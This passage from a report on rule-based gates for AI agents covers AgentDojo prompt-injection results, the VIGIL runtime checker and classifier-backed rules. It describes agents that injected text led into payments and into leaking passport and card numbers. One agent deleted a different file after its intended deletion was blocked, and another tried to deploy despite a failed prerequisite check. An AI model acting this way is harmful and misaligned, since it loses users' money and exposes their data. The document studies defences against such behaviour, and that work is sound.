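In this task, the user lets a document determine the recipient. Neither the request nor the payment history shows whether the document is genuine, so the enforcer would need another fact, such as a list of registered suppliers, or an answer from the user. AgentDojo gives the agent one instruction per task and nobody answers questions, so a gate that asked about the recipient would fail the task. In a real bank, the customer might confirm the payment a moment later, and the fixed rule would then reduce task completion less than the benchmark suggests.

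The zero in the table excludes injected payments to people the user had paid before, which the gate allows. When Yu and colleagues repeated the test with Llama-3.3-70B as the agent, such payments occurred in 11 of 140 cases and totalled $41,250. Of this, $40,000 went out in four instalments during a task where the user had only asked a question.

### Targets that the agent finds by reading

Suppose a manager at the shop asks the agent to refund everyone affected by a kettle recall, and the order numbers are in a notice from the supplier. A rule that requires the user to name each target would block all the refunds, because the manager hasn't named any orders. Without the rule, the agent would pay anyone listed in a forged notice.

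This dilemma can be severe, as in AgentDojo's team-messaging suite, which imitates Slack. Yu and colleagues compiled three sets of rules for the suite from the same written policy.

| Rules | Attack success | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 90.5% |
| Conditions originally written for banking | 18.1% | 28.6% |
| Two further conditions added | 14.3% | 57.1% |
| The same, with one rule repaired | 0.0% | 14.3% |

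The last two sets differ only in the `recipient` rule, which blocked nothing until it was repaired. The repaired rule checks whether the user named the channel, person or web address that the call would affect. With it, the agent completed only about one in seven legitimate tasks. A compiler check that improves the rules can therefore make the agent nearly useless if the rules don't suit the work.

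The loss was smaller in the other suites, at 22.5 percentage points for office work, 8.3 for banking and 5.0 for travel. Yu and colleagues attribute most of the variation to how often legitimate tasks involve targets that the agent finds by reading. The losses in team messaging and office work are statistically significant, while those in banking and travel could be due to chance.

A looser condition blocks fewer legitimate actions but lets some attacks through. In the travel suite, one rule allowed new calendar events as long as the user had asked for some change. When a user asked the agent to send an email, an attacker's text got it to add a hotel booking to the calendar as well. The stricter condition would have refused that event because the user hadn't named it, but it would also have refused legitimate events whose titles the agent fills in from a template.

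A user who names an address hasn't necessarily approved everything the agent might send there. In one attack, a Llama agent sent the user's passport and card numbers to an address that the user had included in the request. The written policy forbids sending such details to an address only if the user hasn't named it, so both the rule and the policy permitted the leak.

A program can also misjudge whether the user named something. In one office task, the user asked the agent to delete file 11, but the gate blocked the deletion. The agent then deleted file 1 instead, and the gate allowed it because the digit 1 appeared in the request as a list number. Without the block, the agent might not have tried to delete the wrong file.

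For the recall, the shop could replace part of the judgement with a factual check that every refunded order contains the recalled kettle. A forged notice could still trigger refunds for kettles that nobody had recalled, but not for televisions. Somebody has to think of a condition like this for each kind of task, and per-request policies are meant to automate that work.

### Compiling a specification while the agent works

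Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, describe a system for agents that use skills, which are reusable packages of instructions, scripts and tools. A skill's documentation often contains rules in ordinary language. For example, a Databricks skill tells the agent to stop if the company's command-line program is missing or out of date. VIGIL turns such text into checks in three stages:

1. *Abstract.* A program converts the agent's tool calls into events, each with an action, named arguments, an output and a record of whether it succeeded.
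2. *Compile.* Claude Opus 4.6 reads the specification and a list of the actions, arguments and values in this run, then drafts rules. A program rejects any rule that uses terms outside the list, and reports clauses that the model could not express.
3. *Verify.* A logic solver tests each rule against the events and identifies the event that broke it.

The Databricks rule requires a successful version check before any other command. In one run, the check did not return an acceptable result, but the agent still tried to deploy its work. VIGIL identified the command it would have blocked. The experiment used harmless substitutes for the real tools, so it did not test what the agent would have done after a refusal.

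Over 152 recorded runs, VIGIL averaged 4.38 seconds. The model call in the second stage took 4.05 seconds, the solver 0.27 and the conversion into events 0.06. Li and colleagues suggest storing the compiled rules for each skill, which would remove the model call from later runs, but they did not measure this.

A rule stored from one run might not cover a tool or an argument that first appears in another, because the model drafts rules from the terms that appear in a single run. A rule that named only the deployment command, for instance, would not apply to a command that deletes a deployment. Li and colleagues found that the list of terms soon stops growing within a run, but this doesn't show that different runs share the same list.

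VIGIL describes the overhead as effectively free, but whether that holds depends on how often the solver runs. If each of 20 calls needed a 0.27-second check, the checks would add 5.4 seconds to the task. Checks early in a task should be faster because they cover fewer events. VIGIL's check is still much slower than the NOMOS gate, which takes a few microseconds.

In return, VIGIL can find violations that involve several actions. Li and colleagues compared it with other systems on 72 runs that broke a skill's rules and 80 that did not.

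| System | Violating runs detected | Compliant runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 of 72 | 8 of 80 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, reading the whole run | 48 of 72 | 5 of 80 |
| Progent | 40 of 72 | 47 of 80 |
| AGENTSPEC | 34 of 72 | 12 of 80 |

The researchers chose and labelled these runs themselves, and many of the violations depend on the order of events or on which file an earlier step had checked. Progent and AGENTSPEC check one call at a time, so the test puts them at a disadvantage. All of Progent's false alarms were harmless calls missing from its list of permissions. On AgentDojo, where a single call is usually enough to identify the violation, VIGIL's F1 score was 94.2 per cent and the model judge's was 94.1.

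Once VIGIL has its rules, the same events always lead to the same verdict, and no text that the agent reads can change the solver's answer. But the model can make mistakes when it translates the specification into rules. One specification restricted bulk calendar changes, but the model left out the word "bulk", so VIGIL flagged an agent that had moved a single appointment. Such a mistake may appear in only some runs if VIGIL drafts new rules each time, whereas with stored rules it would recur until somebody corrected it.

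Like a hook, VIGIL can't check what happens inside a script. In one case, a script created an archive without encrypting it and then deleted the original file. The policy required a check between those two steps, but both happened in a single tool call.

VIGIL can express a rule such as "every refund must be followed by a receipt", but it evaluates such a rule only when the run ends. It can therefore report a missing receipt only after the shop has paid the refund.

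### Rules that call a classifier

VeriGuard uses a model at run time to supply the inputs to its proven code. AWS offers another partial separation by letting a policy in AgentCore call a content classifier. This arrangement would suit one of Ray's example policies, which forbids an agent from emailing personal data to anyone outside an approved list.

A rule might block emails that contain personal data unless the recipient's address is on an approved list. The gate can check the address exactly, but it needs a classifier to detect personal data. The address check, the classifier's threshold and the way the rule combines the two results can all be deterministic. The rule allows any email to an approved address, so the gate could skip the classifier for those emails. For any other recipient, the decision is only as reliable as the classifier's score, and an attacker who can disguise the personal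 data can get the email through. These emails also have to wait for the classifier, much as they would for a guard model.

An operator might add a second classifier to catch violations the first misses. Suppose each misses 10 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless emails, and the rule blocks an email if either flags it. Ray's bounds put the combined miss rate between zero and 10 per cent and the rate of false blocks between 5 and 10 per cent. If the errors were independent, the combined miss rate would be 1 per cent. But if the same wording causes both classifiers to miss the same violations, the second catches nothing extra and may still add false blocks.

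A condition can also give wrong results when no model is involved. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) used 9,930 shell commands to test a checker that examines each command before an agent runs it. The checker tests whether the command's syntax is valid, whether the program it calls exists, and whether that program accepts the options given. The syntax and existence tests were exact. They caught half of the invalid commands and never rejected a valid one.

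Testing options against each program's help text raised the share of invalid commands caught to 95.8 per cent, but it also wrongly rejected 10.0 per cent of valid commands. The checker had missed some genuine options in the help texts. Once it had read those texts, the whole check took a median of 2.55 milliseconds. The check always gives the same answer for the same command and help text.

Althoubi therefore proposes that the exact tests should block a command, but a suspicious option should only produce a warning. When the checker also ignored the most ambiguous kind of option, it gave warnings for 7.0 per cent of valid commands and caught as many invalid ones as before. Althoubi assumes that the agent makes honest mistakes. Warnings would not be enough if an attacker manipulated the agent, because it could ignore them.

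The shop could handle a refund in a similar way when a guard model is uncertain whether the customer agreed to it. The chat application would show the amount and the destination card with a button to confirm them. A customer who had written "yes, but put it on my new card" could then correct the card if the wrong one was shown. Pressing the button would record consent to those exact details, and a fixed rule could check that record.
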